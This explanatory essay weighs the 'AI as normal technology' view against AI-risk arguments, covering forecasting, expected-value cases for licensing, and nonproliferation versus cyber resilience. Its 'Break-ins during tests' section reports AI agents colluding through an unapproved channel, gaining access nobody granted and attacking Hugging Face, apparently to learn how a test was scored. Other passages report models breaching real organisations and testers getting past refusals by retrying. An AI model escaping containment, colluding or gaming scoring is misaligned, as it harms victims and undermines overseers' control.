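The contests also covered much more than geopolitics. The spring questions included how many cars Tesla would deliver and whether OpenAI would file to go public. The bots did better than the professionals on numerical questions and worse on yes-or-no and multiple-choice ones, the usual forms for election questions, though the samples were small. A fair test of the prediction would need many more questions about politics and war.

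Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far, but the bots closed almost the whole gap in about a year. The prediction will keep holding only if the bots' progress levels off near the human standard. Alexander, who helped write AI 2027, says he has never found a decisive refutation of it. He thinks it is a good test of whether the human level is special, and in July he expected a decisive answer within two years.

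Most of these questions are about what will happen, but a system trying to gain power would need to predict what would happen if it took a particular action. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander reports that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI significantly worse at such conditional questions. Experts he spoke to thought it was still behind the best humans. If that gap lasts, overseers would keep an advantage in planning even if AI became better at ordinary forecasts.

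### Break-ins during tests

An AI system that is good at breaking into computers may not need superhuman persuasion or foresight to get past its restrictions. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, disclosed that it had been attacked between 11 and 13 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, and it moved to contain them.

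The agents had been taking a test of their hacking ability. METR investigated independently and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unapproved channel. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the main purpose seemed to be to find out how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

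On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that the company had set up incorrectly. The earliest case was in April. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that harmful software from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident.

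Someone who holds the normal technology view can see these as ordinary failures of containment. By Anthropic's account the tests were misconfigured, and engineers make similar mistakes with all sorts of software. The controls that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend would address the problem directly. A company could cut its tests off from the internet, give each agent only the access it needs and stop a test automatically when agents start to communicate in unexpected ways. Both companies paused some of their work after the incidents, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect after a failed test.

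The dates are harder to reconcile with that view. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents a week after it ended, and four days after the victim made it public. Anthropic disclosed its cases at least three months after the first one, although it may have known about them for part of that time. These incidents happened during tests of dangerous abilities, when a developer has strong reason to watch its models closely. If companies can miss a break-in under those conditions, they could also miss one during routine internal use.

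The harm also began in the companies' own tests, not in a deployed product. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that risks arise "primarily" from deployment, which allows for exceptions. But their argument about earlier tests assumes that a failed test does little damage, which is true only if the system cannot escape the test. Developers need realistic tests to find out whether a model is dangerous at hacking, and the models that are best at hacking are also the most likely to escape.

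The agents also obtained access that nobody had granted them, as people who doubt that control will last have predicted. More than half of the agents in OpenAI's test joined the attack, which is a further problem for any plan to have AI systems watch one another.

The incidents are much weaker evidence of deceptive alignment. If METR is right about the motive, OpenAI's agents had more in common with the boat-racing program that circled for points than with a system hiding its aims until it has power. Narayanan and Kapoor had also considered that an agent might escape, and proposed relying on its potential targets' defences. Hugging Face's defences did not keep the agents out, but the company disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible.

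Under either reading, companies need stricter containment for their tests. If the cause was ordinary carelessness, security standards and liability for damage may be enough to make companies fix it. If developers cannot be relied on to notice what their own agents are doing, outsiders need to inspect the tests as they run. Governments already impose containment rules on laboratories that handle dangerous viruses, even if those laboratories never sell a product. Governments could regulate AI tests the same way without first deciding whether AI is a normal technology.

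## How much weight to give unlikely catastrophes

Requiring a licence to build powerful models would impose more than containment rules for AI tests, because it would burden companies whose models may never harm anyone. Supporters of such measures often argue that even a small chance of catastrophe matters if the catastrophe would be bad enough. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that estimates of that chance are guesses, and that governments should not restrict people's freedom based on them.

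### Probability times harm

The argument for acting on small probabilities uses expected value, a standard way to compare options. To calculate an option's expected value, you multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. A 10 per cent chance of losing £1,000 counts as a loss of £100, so it is worth paying up to £100 to remove the risk. By the same reasoning, a 1 per cent chance of an event that kills all eight billion people counts as 80 million deaths. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, relies on this method when it argues that the harm from an AI catastrophe would be large enough to outweigh a low probability.

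A licensing law can illustrate the method, using made-up numbers. Suppose uncontrollable AI would cause a catastrophe with a loss of 1,000, and licensing would reduce that loss by 30 per cent, or 300. If AI is controllable, licensing prevents nothing and causes a loss of 10 through delayed products and reduced competition. Let *p* be the probability that AI is uncontrollable. Licensing is worthwhile only when *p* × 300 is greater than (1 − *p*) × 10, so *p* must be above about 3.2 per cent.

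Published estimates fall on both sides of that threshold. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Narayanan and Kapoor report in their 2024 newsletter essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, that the median was 3 per cent among the AI experts and 0.38 per cent among the superforecasters. A quarter of the experts gave 12 per cent or more, and another quarter gave 0.25 per cent or less.

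The institute then recruited 22 people who strongly disagreed about the risk and had them work together for eight weeks in 2023. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the median estimate at the end was 0.12 per cent among the sceptics and 20 per cent among the concerned group. The table applies the example to these estimates.

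| Forecasters | Estimate | Expected saving | Expected cost | Does licensing pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical group, 2023 (median) | 0.12% | 0.4 | 10.0 | No |
| Superforecasters, 2022 (median) | 0.38% | 1.1 | 10.0 | No |
| AI experts, 2022 (median) | 3% | 9.0 | 9.7 | No, narrowly |
| AI experts, 2022 (75th percentile) | 12% | 36.0 | 8.8 | Yes |
| Concerned group, 2023 (median) | 20% | 60.0 | 8.0 | Yes |

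The median AI expert would not quite support licensing that cut the loss by 30 per cent, but would if it cut the loss by 33 per cent. The estimates are not strictly comparable because the 2023 project also counted a permanent collapse of civilisation as a catastrophe. Its organisers chose people because they disagreed, so neither group represents experts in general.

The estimates also differ from *p* because they already allow for the precautions that forecasters expect people to take, while a government deciding on a precaution needs to know the risk without it. A reader made this point in a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay, using the example of an asteroid heading for Earth. If everyone expected a mission to deflect it, the forecast risk would be close to zero, but cancelling the mission would be a disaster. The reader thought the problem was worse for AI, because companies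 work on making their systems controllable as part of making a good product, and nobody can say what the risk would be if they did not.

Averaging the estimates doesn't settle the matter either, because the result depends on the type of average. The ordinary average of 0.12 and 20 per cent is about 10 per cent, well above the threshold. The geometric average (the square root of their product) is about 1.5 per cent, well below it. Expected-value reasoning normally uses the ordinary average, so one high estimate that you take seriously can outweigh several low ones. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, argues that the ordinary average misleads when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. He puts the chance of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6 per cent, and thinks the true risk is more likely than not below 3 per cent.

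### Where the numbers come from

In the 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a 1 per cent risk to billions of lives would justify drastic measures if the figure were sound. They consider three ways a forecaster could justify such a figure to a sceptic and argue that none works for extinction caused by AI.

One way to estimate a risk is to count similar past events, as insurers do when they estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of comparable drivers. Statisticians call the set of similar events a reference class. Choosing the class always takes some judgement, but for car accidents a different choice might change the estimate by only about 20 per cent. For AI, forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps predict whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control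 of it.

A forecaster can also calculate the probability from a reliable model. Nobody has seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin agriculture. No comparable model exists for AI, because the risk depends on future inventions and on how governments respond. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but even a correct estimate would not show whether people could control such an AI.

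That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They argue that a good record at predicting elections would not make a forecaster credible about alien landings. They add that ordinary scoring can hardly detect a forecaster who exaggerates rare risks. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a figure below 1 per cent. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two forecasts differ for only about one event in a hundred, and even then the difference barely affects the score. Identifying the better forecaster would take about a hundred million forecasts with a logarithmic score and about a trillion with the squared-error score.

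A contest restricted to rare events would much sooner expose forecasters who exaggerate small probabilities, although skill at predicting ordinary rare events might not carry over to extinction. The essay also gives reasons to expect exaggeration. People who think AI could change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. The logarithmic score also encourages uncertain forecasters to give higher figures, because it imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives a probability of zero to something that then happens.

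Narayanan and Kapoor thought that if anyone's estimates deserved weight, the superforecasters' did, because earlier research had found that specialists predict less accurately. But the Forecasting Research Institute's later study of the same tournament, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, found that superforecasters and specialists had done about equally well. It compared the 169 participants on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the questions covered subjects such as renewable energy, nuclear weapons and AI benchmarks. These results can't show who is right about extinction, but they remove one reason for preferring the superforecasters' lower estimates.

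People who aren't used to thinking about small probabilities can misread even a sound estimate. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist only if their estimate was about a thousand times lower.

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests asking experts how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will happen, asking separately how strong the evidence is that it will not, and treating the rest as ignorance. Suppose you have seen three faces of a die, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six faces has a star, and at most four do. Lohn calls the lower figure belief and the upper one plausibility. If you had to give a single probability, you might say one third, the share of stars among the faces you have seen.

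Two experts who both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25 per cent may know very different amounts. One may have 25 parts of evidence for a catastrophe, 75 against and no ignorance. The other may have 0.1 parts for, 0.3 against and 99.6 of ignorance. For the second expert, belief is 0.1 per cent and plausibility is 99.7 per cent. The licensing threshold of 3.2 per cent lies between them, so a government can't use this expert's evidence to decide whether to adopt the law.

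### If licensing creates new dangers

So far the example has assumed that licensing always reduces the catastrophic loss. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can be sure even whether a policy will raise or lower the risk. Licensing might raise it, for instance by making everyone dependent on a few models with the same flaws.

Suppose that, if AI is controllable, licensing brings a 2 per cent chance of a separate disaster costing 1,000. This adds 20 to the average cost of licensing in that case and raises the threshold from 3.2 to about 9 per cent. Suppose instead that there is no separate disaster, but licensing has a 60 per cent chance of reducing the catastrophic loss by 300 and a 40 per cent chance of increasing it by 300. The average saving falls to 60, and the threshold rises to about 14 per cent. If the two chances are equal,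 licensing isn't worthwhile at any value of *p*.

This is a more serious problem for licensing than a dispute over whether *p* is 1 or 5 per cent. It is also a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote in 2024 that restrictions on AI development were likely to increase the risk of extinction. In a comment on their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander replied that if nobody can estimate the risk well, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it. He agreed that governments should choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but thought they should also check that those policies help if the risk is high.

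Another decision rule is to minimise the greatest regret, meaning how much worse an option turns out than the best option would have. This rule doesn't use probabilities. In the original example, the greatest regret is 300 from not licensing, if AI is uncontrollable, and 10 from licensing, if AI is controllable. The rule therefore favours licensing, whether *p* is 20 per cent or one in a million.

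The rule can also favour much harsher measures. Suppose a ban on advanced AI would prevent the whole loss of 1,000 if AI is uncontrollable, but cause a loss of 200 if it is not. The greatest regret is then 1,000 for doing nothing, 700 for licensing and 200 for the ban, so the rule favours the ban. It could justify an expensive defence against alien invasion in the same way. If the only options are licensing and doing nothing, and licensing might either reduce or increase the catastrophic loss by 300, both have a greatest regret of 300 and the rule doesn't favour either. So even though the rule ignores probabilities, policymakers must still judge which dangers are realistic and how a policy would affect them.

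### Asteroids and nuclear war

Narayanan and Kapoor use the idea of speculative risk to try to make that judgement without a number. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting Earth in 2032. The asteroid's path already determined whether it would hit. The 2 per cent reflected imprecise measurements, and further observations settled the question. But when an analyst puts the risk of nuclear war in the next decade at 10 per cent, the figure mostly reflects how unpredictable people and events are, and more observation is unlikely to remove that uncertainty.

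On this definition, the asteroid was a speculative risk, but nuclear war is not. Narayanan and Kapoor class catastrophic misalignment as speculative too, because it depends on assumptions about AI systems that research could show to be false, in which case the true risk is zero.

Scott Alexander and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project think the distinction is incoherent. Someone with complete knowledge of the future would put the chance of nuclear war at either 0 or 100 per cent too. A single unknown fact, such as whether China's leader plans to invade Taiwan soon, could greatly change the estimate. Forecasters also disagree about nuclear war. On Metaculus, a quarter put the chance of one before 2050 at 16 per cent or less, and another quarter at 40 per cent or more. Two skilled teams also differed by a factor of ten over the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war. Alexander's group concedes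 that AI is harder to forecast, but considers this a difference of degree.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts the distinction but classifies AI differently. It argues that AI risk resembles nuclear war more than a single asteroid, because it depends on billions of decisions about how to use AI, on deliberate misuse and on unexpected behaviour. Both comparisons seem partly right. Experiments could show whether a certain kind of training produces hidden aims, but not whether a company will release a model despite a worrying test result. Research could reduce the risk estimate to nearly zero if it showed that the systems were safe, but if it showed that they were dangerous, the remaining uncertainty would be mostly like the uncertainty about nuclear war.

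The AI Futures Project's second objection is that setting speculative risks aside would be a mistake even if the category made sense. It compares doing so to an argument from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when the economist Tyler Cowen described two groups on 3 March 2020. "Growthers" extrapolated from the rapid spread of the virus in Wuhan and expected a global pandemic. "Base-raters" pointed out that this required unproven assumptions, such as that the virus would spread as easily in other countries, and relied on the fact that the world usually changes slowly. Alexander and his colleagues think governments should have acted on the best guess available. They object to "the paradoxical assumption" that someone who is very uncertain should act as if certain of safety.

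COVID-19 is a favourable example for the objection because the fear came true. The group itself mentions the 1910 scare over Halley's Comet, which proved unfounded. Earlier pandemics also gave people a reference class in 2020, although the group says many people failed to treat them as one. Narayanan and Kapoor do want governments to prepare for speculative risks through research and resilience. The objection therefore applies mainly to their advice against restrictive measures that governments might need before the research is finished.

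### Acting before the evidence arrives

A government that refuses to estimate the risk still has to decide whether to license AI developers. If it accepts the costs in the example and decides against licensing, it acts as if *p* were below 3.2 per cent. Stating that assumption openly would let critics examine it. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024), who works for Metaculus, defends assigning probabilities to rare and unprecedented events because they can be useful for policy. But a government's decision implies a probability only if the government based it on expected value. It could also reject a law for reasons unrelated to *p*, such as considering the law unjust.

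The risk of irreversible harm is a further reason to act early. A country can repeal a bad licensing law, but nobody can correct a mistake that causes extinction. Some people count extinction as an almost infinite loss, because it would also prevent every future life. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of God's existence makes belief rational because the reward is infinite. If a loss is infinite, even a tiny probability of it outweighs every other consideration, and comparing expected losses cannot rank two policies that might each prevent extinction or cause it. The argument from irreversibility only requires counting the lost chance to correct a mistake as an additional harm, without treating that harm as infinite.

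How long a government can wait depends on how quickly the danger might arrive. Suppose *p* is 10 per cent in the example. Licensing now would save an expected 30 and cost an expected 9, a net gain of 21. The government could instead wait until research establishes whether AI can be controlled, and license developers only if it cannot. It would then avoid the cost of 9 and still save the 30, unless the answer came too late for licensing to help. Waiting is better as long as the chance of being too late is below 30 per cent. Forecasters who expect AI to accelerate its own development soon will think that chance is high.

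The calculation also assumes that research gives a clear answer, which may be too optimistic. Rosenberg and colleagues asked their two groups to find the questions resolving by 2030 that would most change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

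The groups disagreed less about the distant future. The sceptics put the chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years at 30 per cent, and the concerned group put it at 40 per cent. Both thought it very likely that AI would surpass humans at almost all economically relevant mental work by 2100, but the concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Some sceptics considered their own low estimates alarming. One called a 1 per cent risk high, and another thought the policy response should be the same for a 1 per cent chance of losing 60 per cent of humanity as for a 25 per cent chance.

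The sceptics generally distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps but said they would respond to real demonstrations of danger. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 may be such a demonstration, but they don't clearly show that AI seeks power.

*Radical Optionality* argues for precaution without estimating the chance of catastrophe. It argues that governments facing deep uncertainty are tempted to delay, but that "delay carries its own risks", and recommends that they keep their options open. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) sets out the assumptions behind this approach, which include a real possibility that AI will bring a change as large as the Industrial Revolution within ten years, great uncertainty about what such AI could do, and an eventual need for some government oversight because of the technology's importance to national security. Narayanan and Kapoor might dispute the ten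 years, but they also advise governments to be ready to change course. The two approaches conflict only when keeping an option open requires restricting someone now.

### Legitimacy and precaution

Narayanan and Kapoor object to such restrictions partly because of what they think a government owes its citizens. Someone who offers odds on a horse race doesn't have to explain them, because nobody has to bet. A government that stops a company from releasing an open-weight model deprives everyone who would have used it, and has to give reasons those people could accept. Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster's unexplained estimate isn't such a reason. They conclude that people who propose restrictions have to prove their case, while opponents don't have to prove that AI is safe.

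Many laws restrict people before any harm occurs. Lawfare gives the example of aviation, where the Federal Aviation Administration has to approve a new aeroplane before it flies. Narayanan and Kapoor accept comparable rules for high-stakes uses of AI, such as medical devices. But nobody reasonably doubts that aeroplanes can crash, and regulators know from earlier crashes what to look for. Aviation therefore shows that precaution can be legitimate, but it doesn't justify precaution against AI escaping human control, which many informed people doubt could happen.

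Alexander and his colleagues reply that the principle would also rule out policies Narayanan and Kapoor favour. For example, reasonable people disagree about whether AI entrenches discrimination, so a strict version of the principle might forbid laws to prevent that. The principle makes more sense as a sliding scale: the more intrusive a law is, the less controversial its justification must be.

Kapoor and Narayanan took roughly this position in their May 2026 reply to Derek Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They wrote that precaution is sometimes warranted but needs a stronger justification, particularly when a less restrictive alternative exists. They called a government intervention extraordinary to the extent that it is precautionary, burdens people who are not responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. An emergency order banning open-weight models because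 criminals might misuse them would have all three features.

A licensing law aimed at loss of control would need less justification, by Kapoor and Narayanan's criteria, than a ban aimed at misuse by others, as long as it did not also burden developers whose models posed no such danger. It would be precautionary, but a legislature could pass it in the normal way. It would mainly burden the companies whose own systems might escape, and those companies would be responsible for any resulting harm.

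Kapoor and Narayanan give historical examples of how precautionary laws can change. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to publish any bomb-making instructions on the internet. The version that became law applied only to people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. The US government also restricted the export of encryption software until court rulings and a change of policy loosened the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. But the FBI's surveillance powers grew after terrorists began using dynamite, and they say the country accepted this increase in government power. They fear that a system for restricting AI would last in the same way, because each new technology would give a reason to extend it.

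Precaution against one risk can also make another worse. *Radical Optionality* acknowledges that calls for early AI regulation can resemble the calls that led to excessive regulation of nuclear energy. In a list of problems that earlier generations should have prepared for, the AI Futures Project regrets that countries did not build more nuclear power stations to limit climate change. If fear of accidents was part of the reason, precaution against those accidents made climate change worse.

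Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend two tests for policy under uncertainty. Value pluralism means preferring policies that people with very different values can accept. Robustness means preferring policies that still help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them are wrong. Suppose a rule on reporting AI incidents would save 50 in the example if AI is uncontrollable, and 2 if it is controllable, by preventing ordinary accidents. The rule is beneficial at every value of *p*, but if *p* is 20 per cent, its expected gain is only 11.6, compared with 52 for licensing. A government that adopted only robust policies would give up most of the protection if the concerned forecasters were right. It could adopt both policies, so the reporting rule's robustness is not in itself a reason to reject licensing.

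### Inequality, power and democracy

Spending time and money on an unlikely catastrophe can also leave less for other harms. Narayanan and Kapoor list many that fall short of catastrophe but affect whole societies, including mass job losses in some occupations, inequality, concentrated power, surveillance, the decline of the free press and the weakening of democracy. They argue that if AI is a normal technology, these systemic risks are far more important than extinction. People and organisations would cause them by using AI to pursue their own interests, even if no system escaped control. The Industrial Revolution caused similar harm when it crowded workers into cities under harsh conditions.

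The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes "decisive" risks, such as a sudden takeover by AI, from "accumulative" ones, in which smaller harms gradually undermine society until it collapses. Narayanan and Kapoor share her interest in gradual harm but doubt that it would threaten humanity's existence. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) accepts that highly capable AI could pose extreme risks, but argues that more urgent harms should come first because researchers have limited resources.

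The AI Futures Project does not dismiss these harms, but objects that they also fail the tests Narayanan and Kapoor apply to extinction. For example, nobody has a precise model of how AI will affect social trust, and AI might even improve it. This is a fair objection to demanding precise probabilities for only one kind of risk. But systemic harms have closer precedents. Historians can study how earlier technologies affected wages and newspapers, and governments can adjust their response as AI's effects develop, which they could not do after an extinction.

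The group also disputes that research neglects ordinary harms. It estimated in 2025 that papers on subjects such as bias and fairness outnumbered those on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one at major AI conferences. If that is right, an additional researcher might achieve more by working on misalignment, even if it is the less likely problem. But the ratio is no guide to where legislators should spend their effort, because a law against one kind of harm may make the other worse.

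Licensing is the clearest case. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to concentrate power by reducing competition, and that harm could easily exceed the 10 assumed in the example. The AI Futures Project argues that the proposed restrictions are mostly limits on large companies or agreements between countries, and would reduce both the concentration of power and the risk of misalignment. The effect of a licensing law would depend mostly on whether it restrained the largest companies or protected them from competitors.

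## Restricting access or strengthening defences

Governments can try to keep powerful AI away from people who might misuse it by requiring licences, controlling exports of computer chips or forbidding developers to publish model weights. Narayanan and Kapoor call such policies nonproliferation because they limit how many actors can obtain the technology. They prefer to build resilience, which protects people no matter who has it. Most people in the debate see some role for both approaches but disagree about which one to rely on and how long restrictions can last.

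### Two places to stop an attack

Suppose criminals want to use an AI model to break into a hospital's computers and lock its records until it pays. Nonproliferation means trying to keep the model away from them, for example by licensing its developer or banning the release of its weights. Resilience means preparing for an attack in case they get the model anyway. The hospital repairs its software, watches its network for intruders and keeps offline copies of its records, so that the attack fails or does little damage.

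Restrictions on access burden AI developers and everyone who would have used the model lawfully, while hospitals, software companies and taxpayers pay for resilience.

The two approaches also fail differently. Suppose 100 criminal groups would each attack a hospital if they had the model, and each attack would have a 20 per cent chance of success. With no policy, you would expect 20 successful attacks. Keeping the model from 90 of the groups would reduce that from 20 to 2. Defences that lowered the success rate to 5 per cent would reduce it from 20 to 5, and both policies together would reduce it to 0.5. If someone then stole the weights and published them, the restriction would no longer stop any of the groups. You would expect 20 successful attacks again if the hospitals had relied on the restriction alone, but 5 if they had also improved their defences.

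Narayanan and Kapoor call nonproliferation brittle for this reason. Resilience tends to fail in one organisation at a time, and the hospitals with the least money stay exposed the longest. Resilience also offers little protection against attacks that have no good defence.

### Uranium and chips

People often compare AI with nuclear weapons, whose spread governments have managed to slow. In their reply to Derek Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that this took a treaty, an international inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. They think the restrictions were enforceable, to some extent, because nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to get.

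Kapoor and Narayanan see no equivalent for AI. The main techniques are public, and rival states can match the best models within months. Training also keeps getting cheaper, so enforcement has to reach ever more people. A government might begin by watching the few data centres large enough to train a frontier model. If the same training later needs a tenth of the computing power, the government has to watch every data centre at least a tenth as large. It would also have to ban open-weight models and restrict who can use the closed ones over the internet. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of restrictions where they would stop, and whether they would require approval for every new model or limit researchers' movement between countries.

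Figures from Epoch AI show how quickly the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability can fall. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Less than six months later, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that scored 148.2 on Epoch's index of general capability, against 150.0 for GPT-5. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used about one eleventh as much computing power for training, though it labels its estimate for GPT-5's training speculative.

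Supporters of restrictions reply that AI does have a physical bottleneck. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips, which only a few companies can make, and the data centres that hold them use enormous amounts of electricity. A government can count chips and locate large buildings much more easily than it can track a copied file. Export controls can therefore slow a rival even if its engineers know how to train such a model.

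Kapoor and Narayanan regard chip export controls as a modest measure on which reasonable people can disagree. They doubt that the controls do much to keep dangerous abilities from spreading, because open-weight models are only months behind the frontier. But a short lag doesn't prove that the controls have failed, since it might have been shorter without them.

Chip controls have a clearer limit because running a finished model takes far less hardware than training one. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on long simulated cyberattacks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that one run cost roughly $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Once a developer has published a dangerous model, a shortage of chips will not stop many criminals from using it.

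That makes the decision to publish a model's weights more serious. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. AISI notes that publishing the weights permanently ends these options, and that users can often undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of the institute's tasks, the testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times.

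The safety case for restrictions is strongest where defences may never be good enough. A company can repair a software flaw within days, but a vaccine against a new virus takes months to develop and distribute. A superintelligent system that no one could contain would be a more extreme case. Restrictions that only delay such dangers are still valuable, because they give researchers time to work on alignment or new kinds of defence.

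Kapoor and Narayanan's warning about escalation also has some support. In May 2026 they wrote that governments might soon control which AI products companies could share. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, reports that in June the Trump administration used export controls to block distribution of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after reports that someone had bypassed Fable's safeguards on cyber tasks. American export controls could not stop Z.ai from publishing GLM-5.2 the same month. The government did move from restricting chips to restricting models, though one case does not show that harsher measures will follow.

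### Early access for defenders

The two views come closest on restricted early access, in which a developer lets defenders use a new model before the public can. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access so they could repair their software before attackers had anything comparable. AISI found that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from the same month, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability since it began testing in 2023.

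A programme like Glasswing restricts access to build resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan call it important but insufficient, and accept that limiting access to advanced systems might help in the short run. They also say that well-run voluntary tests before release could give defenders more time to prepare. Someone who holds the AI safety view can support the programme as practice for more dangerous models.

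Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, provides the best evidence that early access can work. In February 2026 an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox, more than Mozilla had received from all sources in any month of 2025, according to Anthropic. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high-severity. It then got access to Mythos Preview and fixed 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

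Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the change both to more capable models and to much better techniques for directing them and filtering out false reports. Mozilla also has a professional security team and can send an update to hundreds of millions of users. A school that relies on one part-time technician could not have made the same use of the model.

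Another problem is choosing which defenders get access. ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face hack* objects that only a few hundred approved organisations can use the most capable American models for cyber work, and that nobody drawing up such a list can know who will be attacked next. Everyone who runs Firefox benefits when Mozilla repairs it, so this matters less for widely used software than for a hospital's own network, which may contain mistakes that no outside supplier will look for.

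### How long the head start lasts

The head start ends when attackers can get a similar model, so the lag between closed and open-weight models roughly measures it. Epoch AI earlier put the average lag in general capability at 3 months. AISI measured the lag in cyber ability by finding the older closed model that a new open-weight model roughly matched. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed like models from February on short tasks and about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on long simulated attacks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a similar figure for its successor, GLM-5.3.

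| Source | Published | Ability measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber, open-weight models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber, open-weight models from 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

*How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones and concluded that the public ones underestimate open models' lag by almost a factor of two. The post acknowledges that its data were imperfect. If the conclusion is right, a lag in general capability of four months, as measured on public benchmarks, could be closer to eight.

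The lag also depends on the skill. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, and beat both Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It trailed both on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn real vulnerabilities into working attacks. Z.ai had trained it specifically to find vulnerabilities, so a developer that concentrates on one dangerous skill can apparently catch up on that skill much sooner than the average lag would imply.

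Judging by the models then available, the security writer Tom Uren was premature when he argued in Lawfare in June that progress in open-weight models had made the debate over Mythos moot. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber work when it came out, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. Counting back from then by Epoch's estimate of the lag between open and closed models would put GLM-5.3's overall cyber ability level with the best closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview.

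If the lag stayed the same, an open-weight model as capable as Mythos Preview would have been due in October or November 2026. AISI warned against this sort of extrapolation because its results could not show whether open-weight developers would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made. Defenders should still plan as if they have only months, because they gain nothing by finishing late.

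Selling access to a closed model can shorten defenders' head start, since a criminal who gets past the safeguards does not have to wait for open weights. A developer can also give defenders a short head start on an open-weight model. Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks while it strengthened safety controls, and gave selected security partners earlier access. Two weeks is enough to repair some urgent flaws, but few hospitals could update all their systems in that time.

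### Finding flaws and repairing them

Kapoor and Narayanan are optimistic about cybersecurity partly because defenders have coped with superhuman tools before. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs until one crashes it, which often reveals a flaw. A symbolic execution engine works out which inputs would reach each part of the code. Both can find flaws on a scale no person could, and both have been freely available for years. Defenders benefited more than attackers because they had more access to their own systems and funded much of the work. Google has since added language models to its fuzzing tools.

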